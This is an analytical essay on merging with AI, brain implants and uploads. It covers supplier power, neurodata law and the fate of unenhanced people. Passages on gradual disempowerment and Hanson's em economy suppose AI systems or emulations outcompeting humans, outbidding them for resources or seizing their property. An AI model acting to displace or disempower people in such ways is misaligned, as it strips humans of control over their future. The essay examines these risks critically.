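The bioethicist Leon Kass fears that complete technical control over human nature would turn people into contented cows, like the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that Huxley's rulers deliberately stunted their citizens' minds, which is the opposite of enhancement. He is right about the novel, but people might also choose that contentment for themselves, or employers might prefer contented workers.

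The philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about people whose genes were chosen by others without their consent. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he says that knowing this may leave them less free to choose their own lives and may undermine relations between free and equal people. Bostrom replies that such a person would have as much choice as if chance had selected her genes, and perhaps more, because health and talent usually give people more options than they take away. He adds that predictions in the 1970s that children conceived by IVF would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of their origins proved entirely false. Another philosopher, Hans Jonas, writes that today's planners will hold power over their defenceless descendants. Bostrom answers that the descendants will have better technology and could undo whatever they disliked.

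These replies work well for health or memory, but much less well for changes to what people want. If parents chose genes that made their daughter unusually obedient, she might be able to reverse the change as an adult, but she might never want to. Parents already shape their children's desires, but a child can resist her upbringing with a temperament that nobody designed. *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* extends the worry to adults, since a system that at first helps someone satisfy her desires may later help form them.

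This is a problem for premise 4 of the case for merger, that people choose the steps for themselves. Over many generations, each generation makes choices for the next, so nobody would have chosen the whole change even if every adult chose freely.

### Is it like growing up?

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for most of us to become posthuman. He describes someone who at first feels healthier, concentrates more easily and hears structure in music that she used to miss. At 170 she speaks a language that grew out of English and that can express thoughts no human could have. She listens to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

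Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the mountain reports plains, forests and a sea, and it would be odd for the villagers to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley. Similarly, the lives humans can live are a small part of all possible lives, so it would be surprising if they included all the best ones. This is a good reason to explore, but the unexplored lives may well include the worst ones too, and he agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

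He answers the worry that the posthuman wouldn't be us by comparing the change to growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as a baby, and very different feelings. If our standard for remaining the same person is loose enough for her to meet it, then someone who changed no more profoundly in becoming posthuman would meet it too. If the standard is so strict that becoming posthuman would fail it, then growing up fails it as well, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child.

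The generous standard may undermine the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that this reason makes sense only on the intuitive view of personal identity, while the usual reason for thinking we can become posthuman makes sense only on a revisionary one.

The comparison does show that a huge change in abilities isn't bad in itself. But an adult, unlike a baby, may have a marriage, friends and half-finished work to abandon. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who strongly opposes it. He says that a person would most clearly remain herself if she added abilities without losing old ones, changed gradually, chose each step freely and could still use her old abilities at times. She should also keep her memories, many of her desires and relationships, and a sense that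 the change fits her life story. Yet in his own example, which illustrates Agar's point well, a person whose abilities are still within the human range gives up weekends in the pub with old friends for new friends who discuss weightier things than football.

Children also know roughly what they will become, because they live among adults, but nobody has lived among posthumans. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), which Blackford discusses, the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach us something we could learn in no other way and also change the values by which we judge them. Before such an experience, a person can't work out whether it will be good for her, because she doesn't know what it will be like and has no obvious way to choose between her present values and her later ones. The table gives invented scores out of ten for the woman in the choir.

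| | Judged by her values before | Judged by her values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She stays as she is | 8 | 3 |
| She enhances herself | 4 | 9 |

Suppose a person's present values favor staying as she is, but the values she would have after radical enhancement favor enhancing. Agar argues that she should decide by her present values. Bostrom mentions a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and acquainted with it. But she can't become fully acquainted with a posthuman life without living one.

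Her enhanced friends' delight would be weak evidence that enhancement is good, because the change gave them the values they judge it by. Her contentment if she refuses would be no stronger evidence for refusing, because she would have kept the values that approve of that choice. Paul's point therefore doesn't favour either choice, but it does rule out the ordinary way of choosing.

Blackford replies that people make choices like this all the time, when they have a child or train as doctors, because their present values include some openness to change. In his view, radical enhancement is different because nobody has done it, so there are no mentors or role models. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says it is less like training to be a doctor than like a young American's open-ended trip to Europe to "find herself", and that it is highly risky. One person could reduce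 the risk by waiting for others to go first, but humanity as a whole can't, because there is no other species whose experience it could learn from.

### Enhanced descendants and AI heirs

In one possible world a thousand years from now, our enhanced descendants are in charge, and *Hamlet* interests them about as much as picking out lice interests us. In another, AI systems trained on human books, letters and films are in charge. They love *Hamlet*, speak our languages and argue about fairness in terms we would recognise. This comparison assumes that the AIs are conscious and really hold these values rather than just describing them well, though neither would be easy to establish.

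| | Enhanced descendants | AIs that learned from human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | An unbroken line of parents and children | No human parents, though humans built them |
| Memory | Records and family stories, which may bore them | More records than any person could read |
| Values | Ours, after many generations of change | Ours, as far as training instilled them |
| Consent | Adults may have agreed to each step | Most people may never have had a say |

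Descent, which looks like the obvious difference, is largely a matter of classification. Agar defines humans as a biological species, a population whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders. Suppose geneticists rearranged a chromosome in every embryo, so that the next generation could breed only among themselves. By this definition a new species would replace ours, though its members would laugh, quarrel and fall in love just as we do. It is hard to see what anyone would have lost. According to Vox, Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium on worthy successors, told his audience that they needn't tie their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes", and to that extent he is right. Descent still matters indirectly, because most people want their own children and grandchildren to have a future, and an AI that loves *Hamlet* would not satisfy that wish.

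Memory matters because people want others to remember them and finish what they started. An AI could do both as well as a descendant, and perhaps better. But a locked library also preserves records, so memory is worth little unless somebody cares about what is remembered.

Values matter more, but that doesn't mean they should stay as they are. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had foreseen the future better, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many reasons for going to war. How values change is more important than how much they change. People who give up a taboo after arguing about it can explain their reasons to those who still hold it. If people stop missing their children because employers preferred workers who didn't, they have no such reasons. Competition could cause enhanced humans to lose our values, and careless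 training could prevent AIs from acquiring them.

Consent matters even if the successors are admirable. If a wiser and kinder country conquered yours, you would still have a complaint. Blackford raises a related objection to the writer Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create cosmic beings far beyond its understanding. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt that goal unless it serves values they already have. Radical enhancement and replacement by AI could each happen with or without consent. Adults might choose each enhancement freely or under heavy pressure, and voters could conceivably agree to AI successors.

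Supporters of merger need a standard under which our enhanced descendants count as us and AIs don't. If they require successors to share our tastes and experiences, many radically enhanced people wouldn't qualify, so merger would also replace humanity. If they require only that successors inherit enough of our culture and values, some AIs might qualify. Descent separates the two groups, but mainly as a matter of classification. Survival separates them better, because a person who lives through the change has a claim to be one of us that no AI has. But that claim doesn't extend to descendants born after the change began.

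A better standard is whether the successors' values grew out of ours for reasons we could have understood, and whether people agreed to the change. A slow merger that people chose could meet it, and so could a slow handover to AIs that people had trained with care and freely accepted. A merger that competition forced on everyone within a few years would probably fail it.

An AI could be a worthy successor and still have no right to push living people aside, just as a nephew has no right to move into his aunt's house while she is living there, even if he would look after it best. Enhanced humans, however clearly they descended from us, would also have no right to push aside people who preferred to stay as they were.

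## Who would control the technology and the people who depend on it?

Someone could freely agree to merge with AI and then depend on one company for the rest of her life. She would need its software to stay connected and its engineers to repair the device. If she uploaded, her existence would depend on its computers. The table shows what a supplier could do to each kind of customer, assuming that uploads are conscious.

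| Power | Over someone with an implant | Over an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Updating software | Change how the device reads her brain or what it sends back | Change her memories, moods or wishes |
| Reading data | See whatever the implant records | Inspect the whole state of her mind |
| Switching off | Take away the device but leave her brain | Stop her life until someone restarts it |
| Copying | Copy her recorded data | Run any number of her at once |
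| Deleting | Erase her recorded data | Kill her, if no copy remains |

Software updates can help people, as Neuralink's did for Noland Arbaugh after some of his implant's threads came loose. But an update could also make a device worse for its user and more profitable for its maker. If a future implant could suggest ideas, its maker could sell a shoe company first place among the suggestions. On a phone the user would see an advertisement, but with the implant the brand might just come to mind, and she would have no easy way to tell the suggestion from her own taste.

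An upload would be far more exposed to control by whoever ran it. A company that ran an uploaded accountant could make 500 copies of her for the tax season and delete 499 of them in May. If she refused a job, the company could restore her to the minute before it asked, put the request differently, and repeat this until some version of her agreed. That version would remember being asked only once, and her agreement would be almost no evidence that she was willing.

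### Patients whose suppliers failed

Companies have already left people with unsupported devices in their bodies. Second Sight's Argus II retinal implant gave some blind people a crude sense of light and dark. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped a few times and shut down as she changed trains in a New York subway station, according to Science Friday.

Her device had failed, but in 2019 Second Sight began to phase out the whole product. Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company* reports that the company was in serious financial trouble, and that its decision left more than 350 users without the support and upgrades it had promised. One user who phoned learned that the company had just laid off its staff. An implant that no longer works may still interfere with MRI scans and be painful or expensive to remove.

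People who depended on Second Sight's retinal implants could lose their sight again without anyone at the company intending it, because only Second Sight could maintain the devices and it ran short of money. Anyone whose thinking relied on an implant would face the same risk and have more to lose.

In the second case, a patient lost a device that still worked. Rita Leggett, an Australian, had had epilepsy since birth. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how surgeons gave her an implant at 49 that warned her of coming seizures. According to the Miami Herald, she was one of 15 patients in a trial that began in 2010 and used a device from the company NeuroVista. She came to feel that she and the device were one. In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and surgeons later removed the implant.

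She wanted to keep the device, but accounts differ on whether the removal was forced. Some say it was removed against her will. Others say she consented and was grateful to the staff, who let her keep it for as long as they could. The staff also had a medical reason to remove it, since no company would be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the wound became infected.

The ethicist Marcello Ienca and his colleagues argue that the removal may have breached her human rights, because the company had created a new person and then ended that person's existence. That is a strong claim to base on one patient. *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a study based on interviews with six patients from the first trial of such a device, found that most felt more in control of their daily lives but did not feel they had become someone else, though one felt fused with the device. So an implant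 can become part of how some people understand themselves, and doctors can't assume that removing it will leave them as they were before.

Leggett's case also shows that a right to keep an implant would do little good unless someone had a duty to maintain the device. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. A law could require makers to set aside money for lifelong support and to deposit their designs with a third party so that another firm could take over. This might work for implants, but uploads would be far more expensive. The lowest estimate of the cost of running an early emulation is $20,000 an hour, or about $175 million a year, and if an upload's supplier went bankrupt, its creditors would own the machines she ran on.

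### Who owns the companies

Private investors fund the leading implant makers. According to Sonsöz's *Neuralink’ten Tarihi Adım*, Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 in a round led by ARK Invest, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, which valued the company at about $9 billion. By July 2026, investors trading existing shares valued it at more than $42 billion, according to 金融界's *Neuralink估值突破420亿美元大关！全球资本对BCI融资热情高涨，产业高成长* (2026). The second figure is less reliable because such trades often involve few shares. They also bring the company no new money. Elon Musk controls both Neuralink and the company that makes the Grok AI models, so he could end up supplying both the implant and the AI in a merged mind.

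Altman is in a similar position, since he runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that OpenAI contributed an undisclosed amount to the startup's $252 million seed round (its first major fundraising). Altman therefore had an interest on both sides of the deal, which critics call circular. OpenAI's money helps raise the value of Merge Labs, and if Merge Labs succeeds, its users will probably become OpenAI customers.

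OpenAI says that brain-computer interfaces are an important way for people to interact more naturally with AI, and that Merge Labs is developing safer ones that carry more data. OpenAI will also work with the startup on scientific models and research tools. This explains why OpenAI might want the technology, but not how it kept its chief executive's interests out of the decision.

Neuralink and Merge Labs have rivals. Precision Neuroscience (2026) announced a $250 million funding round in September, co-led by Bill Ackman's firm Pershing Square, with Abu Dhabi's Mubadala Capital among the other investors. The Daily Upside's *Neurotech Startup Treating Blindness Nabs $1.5 Billion Valuation* describes Science Corp., founded by a former president of Neuralink, as the second most valuable company in the field. This competition gives a customer some bargaining power before surgery but much less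 afterwards, because changing suppliers might require another brain operation.

### What the law protects

Most new laws in this area are about who may collect brain data. Few say anything about a supplier's other powers.

The broadest international text on neurotechnology is a recommendation that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in November 2025. It treats brain data as highly sensitive and opposes using it to manipulate people in politics, medicine or commerce. It also covers consumer products, so its principles would apply to an implant that a healthy person chose to have. But it is not binding, as Lennon (2025) notes in *Mind over machine*. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO official, told Lennon that people need to know these tools are safe and that "if they wish, they can stop using them". But someone who had moved part of her thinking into a device might be unable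 to stop using it, even if she had the legal right to.

Chile has gone further than any other country to protect brain data, amending its constitution in 2021 to cover brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then sued Emotiv, an American company that had recorded his brain's electrical activity with a headset and stored the data on its servers. Emotiv said he had consented and that it had anonymized the data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and held that using such data for research required specific consent. The ruling shows that a court can enforce a right over brain data against a foreign company. But Girardi could take his headset off and didn't need the recordings to think, so the case doesn't show how well a court could protect someone who depends on an implant.

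By early 2026, ten US states had drafted bills on neural data and four had passed them: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that Colorado's law covers such data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. A company that used brain signals to guess a customer's mood might therefore fall outside the law.

Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, objects that many of the state definitions leave out the nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord. His deeper objection is that AI can infer a great deal about people's minds from data that isn't neural. This matters especially for merger, because if a woman thinks alongside an AI all day, its record of her questions and of which suggestions she accepted could reveal more about her than her brain signals do.

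The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices only case by case, and can't regulate medical devices directly, which is the FDA's job. The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the commission to study neural data and recommend rules. An implant for healthy people would probably still need the FDA's approval, because federal law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it to affect how the body works. The FDA would judge whether the implant is safe and effective, but not whether its maker should be able to change a customer's thoughts ten years later.

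The European Union has no specific legal category for brain data, according to HeadTopics' *Neurodatos*, though its general data protection law applies. Its medical device rules cover some equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull for non-medical purposes, and its AI Act bans certain harmful kinds of manipulation. In September 2026 the European Commission's ethics advisers argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that data protection is too narrow a basis for regulation. They want governments to look at the whole system, including the devices, models, cloud services and their operators' business practices. This would come much closer to covering the powers in the table, but it is advice, not law.

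China's policy mainly promotes the brain-computer interface industry. According to 金融界, the national five-year plan includes the technology, state funds invest in it, and insurance covers some of the surgery. Ethics guidelines from 2024 put medical uses first and call for strict supervision of research on enhancement, but they aren't legally binding.

Governments may also want the brain data that suppliers hold. allAfrica's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?* reports the UN Secretary-General's warning that courts could one day use recordings from a gaming headset as evidence. For two decades, police in India have used a brain-wave test meant to show whether a suspect took part in a crime. According to Moens, in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens’ minds*, they have used it in hundreds of serious cases, although it has little scientific basis and Indian courts don't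 admit the results.

### What rights would an upload have?

None of these laws deals with uploads. The EU's data protection law doesn't cover the dead, so a scan of a woman's brain made after her death might have less protection than her shopping history had while she was alive. An emulation of her would probably count as a file belonging to whoever held it, rather than to her heirs.

To be safe from the company running her, an upload would need at least a right not to be copied, edited, paused or deleted without her consent, and a right to move to another company's computers. These rights would be hard to enforce, because copying her would leave no mark on the original and the copy could run in another country. She would also need a way to show that she had consented without someone resetting her to an earlier state and asking again until she agreed. For example, an outside body could keep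 a log that the company can't alter.

Lawmakers might hesitate to grant uploads rights such as protection from deletion while nobody can test whether uploads feel anything. If they feel nothing, a ban on deleting them would be expensive and protect nobody. Allowing deletion seems a much worse mistake if they do feel, because it would permit killing. Governments could avoid both mistakes by forbidding anyone to run an upload until its legal status was settled.

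Giving uploads full civil rights would raise another problem. If every upload could vote, a candidate could win an election by making a million copies of one supporter. A limit on copying would therefore protect other people from uploads, as well as uploads from their suppliers.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could lose control of their future even if no supplier abused its power and no AI system tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need people. Workers receive around 60 percent of American national income, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, and they need soldiers and officials, who could refuse an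 order.

If AI did all of this work better, people would no longer be needed, and much of the pressure to look after them would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used automated police could hold elections and still have little reason to do what voters wanted.

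Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage to one part of society can spread to the parts that people might hope would correct it. Companies can spend the profits from AI on persuading politicians and the public to allow more of it. If the state shares out the wealth, people come to depend on the state. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but can no longer decide where society is going. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities.

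*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts, noting that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because people who were losing their jobs could vote, strike or demand limits while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that held back would fall behind others, and that without international coordination, limits would probably only buy time. Their argument shows how people could lose influence, but it remains uncertain whether they would act in time to prevent it.

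Merging with AI could keep companies and governments dependent on people for valuable work, but only while the human half contributes something. Results from chess and other teamwork between humans and AI suggest that this contribution stops once AI is clearly better. An employer would then have no reason to hire the merged worker over her AI half alone.

Merger could also hide people's loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much of the economy goes to AI rather than to workers and owners, and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Suppose a merged trader earns $1 million a year and never overrules her AI half. The statistics would show $1 million in wages and thousands of human decisions. Kulveit and colleagues already consider distinguishing AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces their influence an open research problem, and it would be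 harder still if both happened inside one person's head.

Uploading might speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which uploaded people run an economy too fast for anyone else to compete in. Because of competition, most workers are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Nearly all of humanity has lost its say, even though every worker is an uploaded human or a copy of one.

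Kulveit and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy, AI delegates that would represent a person's interests and keep up with the competition on her behalf. A delegate would give her some of what people want from merger without surgery, and she could dismiss it. She would still need to be sure it worked for her and not for the company that built it.

### If everyone owned their own

Some technologists think everyone should have the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation places Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in a camp that favours individual control of advanced AI. It says an opposing camp, led by Anthropic, trusts centralisation more. In its account, Zuckerberg argues that only individualism can keep superintelligence from making humanity dysfunctional.

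There is a good case for dispersed ownership of these technologies. Dictators have always needed many people to obey them, and automated armies would remove that check. If millions of people had enhanced abilities of their own, a would-be dictator would again have to take them into account. Dispersed ownership would also limit the harm from any one bad update or bankruptcy, and make it harder for a single upload to dominate everyone else. Personal computers are an encouraging precedent, since they gave ordinary people machines that only governments and large organisations could previously afford.

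A person who buys an implant controls it only if she can use it without the maker's permission, have someone else repair it and refuse an update. Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant, could not get upgrades from any company other than its maker. Uploads would be even harder to own, because almost nobody could afford the chips that an early one would need.

Ownership may also lose its value. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A person who owned her implant outright could find it obsolete in five years and have to accept a new supplier's terms to keep up.

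Even lasting ownership would only spread power among humans, and each of them would still face pressure to let the AI half decide more. If a million merged traders each owned their AI half and stopped checking its trades, humans would no longer control the market, even though no company or dictator had taken it over.

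## What would happen to people who are not enhanced?

If one person in ten merged with AI and everything went well for them, more than seven billion people would be left out. A bus driver who couldn't afford an implant would lose her job much as she would have if nobody had merged. It might not comfort her that the mind now planning the routes had once been human. To her, the merged would be a separate party, although advocates of merging argue that no separate party would displace humanity.

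People who are not enhanced might do somewhat better under merged humans than under AI systems, since many merged humans would have unenhanced parents, friends or children. But such ties last only a generation or two. Unenhanced people's prospects depend more on whether they could merge later, what rights they would have if they didn't, and what they would live on.

### Would everyone be able to join?

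Optimists expect enhancement to spread as phones and vaccines did. The first handheld mobile phone cost nearly $4,000 when it went on sale in the 1980s, and most of the world's adults now own a far better one. Vaccines reach poor countries because governments and charities pay for them. The AI part of a merged mind might also become cheap, since a company can copy software for almost nothing.

Pessimists such as Torres expect the rich to keep merger with AI for themselves. An article in The Conversation warns that in a world as unequal as ours, transhumanism would probably make inequality much worse. The history of treatments that need surgeons or clinics gives this view some support. Cochlear implants have been on sale since the 1980s, but they still cost tens of thousands of dollars with surgery, and most people who could benefit don't have one. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and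 one cycle in the United States still usually costs more than $10,000. Ranking the embryos can add about the same amount.

Brain implants for healthy people have no price yet, because nobody sells them. Upkeep may matter more than the first operation. If a device cost $10,000 and became obsolete after five years, a user who kept replacing it would spend $100,000 over 50 years. A one-off subsidy therefore wouldn't keep a poor person enhanced.

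Mobile phones took about thirty years to reach most people. The delay did little lasting harm, because owning a phone in 1990 didn't let anyone take over the economy before the rest of the world had one. Merging with superhuman AI a few years before everyone else might let some people do that.

Making enhancement cheaper can't give everyone more of a good whose value lies in having more than others. If every applicant to a university gained seven IQ points, the university would still have the same number of places. Other benefits spread to people who are not enhanced. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement could make whole societies more productive. An unenhanced patient also gains if an enhanced chemist finds a cure for her disease. Unenhanced people could therefore become healthier and richer than anyone is today while losing nearly all their influence.

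### Would the enhanced count for more?

Most people now accept that everyone has the same basic rights, although some people reason far better than others. Buchanan explains this by treating personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons and answer to others for what she does is a person, and being better at this doesn't make her more of one. He concludes that enhanced people would still be persons, with the same moral status as the rest of us.

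McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asks whether there could be a second moral threshold above ours. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. Many people think it could be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to stop the murder of a thousand others. If supra-persons lived longer and richer lives than we do, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 of them might justify killing one of us, while killing one of them might require saving 2,000 of us.

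McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about people who merely have more of the abilities we already have. But enough improvement might produce a new kind of ability, just as self-consciousness emerged from simpler abilities in animals. For example, a supra-person might feel another person's experiences directly while still reflecting on them from her own point of view. He admits that this proves nothing, but he finds the idea that the only threshold lies just below us "too congenial to be true".

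Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks a moral status higher than that of persons is likely. He compares moral thresholds to the levels at a Spanish school, where students of different ability share the intermediate class but a student who improves enough moves up. We already recognise three levels, for rocks, animals that can feel, and persons, so he expects a fourth somewhere in the vast range above us. He says our failure to describe this level isn't evidence against it, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning that defined it would be capable of that reasoning and so belong there.

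We let scientists harm monkeys to cure human diseases, but not harm people to cure other people. Agar suggests that this may be because nobody has a higher moral status than people. If somebody did, experiments on us could become permissible, and we would be useful subjects because we are closely related to enhanced humans. He assumes that the enhanced would treat us as we deserved, so their good behaviour wouldn't remove the danger.

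The existence of three levels of moral status is weak evidence for a fourth. Agar also wants us to defer to enhanced people who sincerely judge that they have higher status, but many groups in history have sincerely believed that about themselves. Ordinary morality also supports Buchanan's view. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to kill a severely cognitively disabled person for her organs, even if a chimpanzee could outthink her. Anyone who believes this already denies that status simply rises with ability. But as McMahan points out, we then have no clear account of why chimpanzees rank lower.

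Unenhanced people could lose their freedom without losing any moral status. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the philosopher Daniel Wikler, who observes that someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but become incompetent in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. The law then takes away some of her rights to protect her. If most people were enhanced, they would arrange the world to suit themselves, and the rest of us would be unable to cope. Wikler asks whether they would be entitled to restrict our rights for our own good, and answers, "In a word: yes."

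*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent ones, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict the liberties of normal ones. This argument works best if the standard of competence is fixed, and Wikler's farm is meant to show that it changes. It may be better to change the surroundings. If ordinary people couldn't understand enhanced lawyers' contracts, the lawyers could write simpler ones, much as builders add ramps, and nobody would have to lose rights. An enhanced majority might not bother, though. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* raises the possibility that the enhanced would push everyone else out of civil society.

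### When refusing costs a job

Ten equally good applicants for one job each have a 10 percent chance of getting it. If one of them has an implant that raises her chance to 30 percent, the other nine drop to about 8 percent each. This gives them a reason to get implants too, but once all ten have one, each has a 10 percent chance again and has also undergone brain surgery. An eleventh applicant who refuses may have almost no chance. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* traces the worry about such an "arms race" to Francis Fukuyama and the writer Bill McKibben.

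Pressure alone doesn't make a change wrong. Governments force children to learn to read, and few adults wish they hadn't. But learning to read doesn't make people dependent on a supplier or put their lives or identities at risk, as implants or uploading could. Someone who believes that uploading is death has a much stronger reason to refuse than someone who dislikes school. A job offer that required her to upload would be a threat to her.

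People who refuse enhancement could lose their say in politics. If enhanced people thought a thousand times faster than others, a week of public debate would feel to them like 19 years, and they would be tempted to settle matters among themselves. This would fit Kurzweil's remark that people who don't upgrade won't be around long to influence the debate. If refusing enhancement removes people from the debate, the choice isn't really free, and agreement among those who remain isn't good evidence that the others were wrong.

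### An economy of copied minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of how unenhanced people might live. He assumes that cheap brain emulations (ems) are the first machines to match people at nearly all work, and that a typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human.

Wages then fall because firms can copy workers. If an em costs $2 an hour to run and its work sells for $30, firms will keep making copies until the extra labour drives the price down. Hanson expects wages to settle within about four times the running cost, which here means $8 an hour or less. A person who needs $10 an hour for food and rent can't live on that. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) discusses whether ems would earn 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. The difference between $3 and $2.02 an hour matters a great deal to an em, but neither wage would cover a human's food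 and rent.

Humans would live on capital instead, since they owned everything when the ems arrived. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans must quickly retire but that together they are rich and getting richer. He estimates that the economy would double every month, which means growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Even if the human share of wealth fell from 100 percent to 5 percent, humans would be about 200 times richer on average. Someone who began with $1,000 spread across the whole economy would have about $200,000, but people who began with nothing would gain nothing. According to a summary by the Future of Work Podcast (2016), people without money "probably wouldn't survive" unless others provided for them. The poorer half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth.

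Several of Hanson's assumptions now look doubtful. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, but superhuman AI will probably come first. Even on djbinder's most favourable figures for cost and speed, an early em would cost $4,000 for each hour of human work it did, so the price would also have to fall 200-fold to match a worker on $20 an hour.

Human wages would still be at risk without ems, because other AI could do the same work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technical progress might keep wages up for a while, but limited land and energy would probably push them below subsistence in the long run.

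Hanson also assumes that humans keep their property. He points out that we rarely rob or kill retirees, partly because doing so would endanger the laws that protect everyone else. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), replies that ems would live through many generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he says, the chance in a human year would be around 40 percent. The calculation is:

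chance in a year = 1 − (1 − chance per generation)^(generations per year)

Caplan's answer depends on there being about 100 generations a year, or one for every ten years that an em experiences. With a more usual generation of 25 years, there would be 40 a year, and the yearly chance would be 18 percent. If the chance per generation were also ten times smaller, the yearly chance would be 2 percent. Nobody knows the right figure, but even 2 percent a year is a lot for someone who hopes to live another forty years.

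In a second post on Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that humans would prosper if ems were docile and robot-like, but would probably face violent conflict if ems had ordinary human psychology. Supporters of merger want successors who are as human as possible, because only then can they say that humanity survives, but on Caplan's view those successors would be the most dangerous to everyone who had not merged.

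Employers might deliberately make ems (emulated human minds) docile. Scott Alexander, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, expects them to be "lobotomized and drugged" until they are no longer human in any way that matters. Robin Hanson answers that Alexander undervalues people who love their work. That defends the value of hard-working ems' lives, but it doesn't show that employers would leave their minds unaltered. His better answer, in *The Age of Em*, is that brains are too complex for anyone to remove large abilities easily, though he thinks interest in art, sex or parenting might shrink.

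### What could protect people who decline?

The main proposals protect different things.

| Proposal | Protects income? | Protects influence? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public provision | For those who accept | For those who accept | Money for lifelong upkeep |
| Right to refuse | No | No | Courts that enforce it |
| Guaranteed income or shares | Yes | No | The enhanced continuing to pay |
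| Reserved political power | Indirectly | Yes | The enhanced obeying the result |
| Limits on enhancement | Only if AI is limited too | Only if AI is limited too | Agreement between countries |

Public provision is the obvious answer to the problem of cost. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, which discusses Chile's reforms, argues that fair access would dispel fears of an enhanced elite exploiting everyone else. But free implants from the state would not help people who object to enhancement itself, and might make their position worse, because employers and neighbours could say that anyone who fell behind had chosen to.

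A right to refuse enhancement would help them more directly. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* describes a principle called cognitive liberty, which includes the right to alter one's mind with neurotechnology and the right not to. That right to refuse would stop an employer or government from forcing surgery on anyone, but not from preferring people who had it. The United States already bars employers from requiring genetic tests, and a similar law could cover implants, but an employer who paid by results would still end up with enhanced staff.

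*Moral and social reasons to acknowledge the use of cognitive enhancers* argues for a duty to disclose enhancement in competitive selection. Disclosure could make an exam fairer, but in hiring it might help employers favor enhanced candidates.

Income is easier to protect than influence. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off through investments and other income. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this being true. Most people own too little to become better off this way without redistribution. Hanson recommends that everyone have assets or insurance before ems arrive, and a government could arrange this by buying shares for all its citizens now. Shares would be safer than a yearly payment, because a later government would have to seize them rather than just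 stop paying, but neither would be safe from a state that no longer needed its citizens.

Political protection for unenhanced people would have to account for minds that can be copied and run at high speed. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and that em cities might weight votes by speed. If they applied that rule to humans, an unenhanced person's vote would count for a thousandth of a typical em's. Giving each original person one vote, however many copies she had, would avoid this. Unenhanced people could also elect a separate chamber with a veto over laws that affected their rights. Both rules would require the faster, more capable side to accept losing to the slower one.

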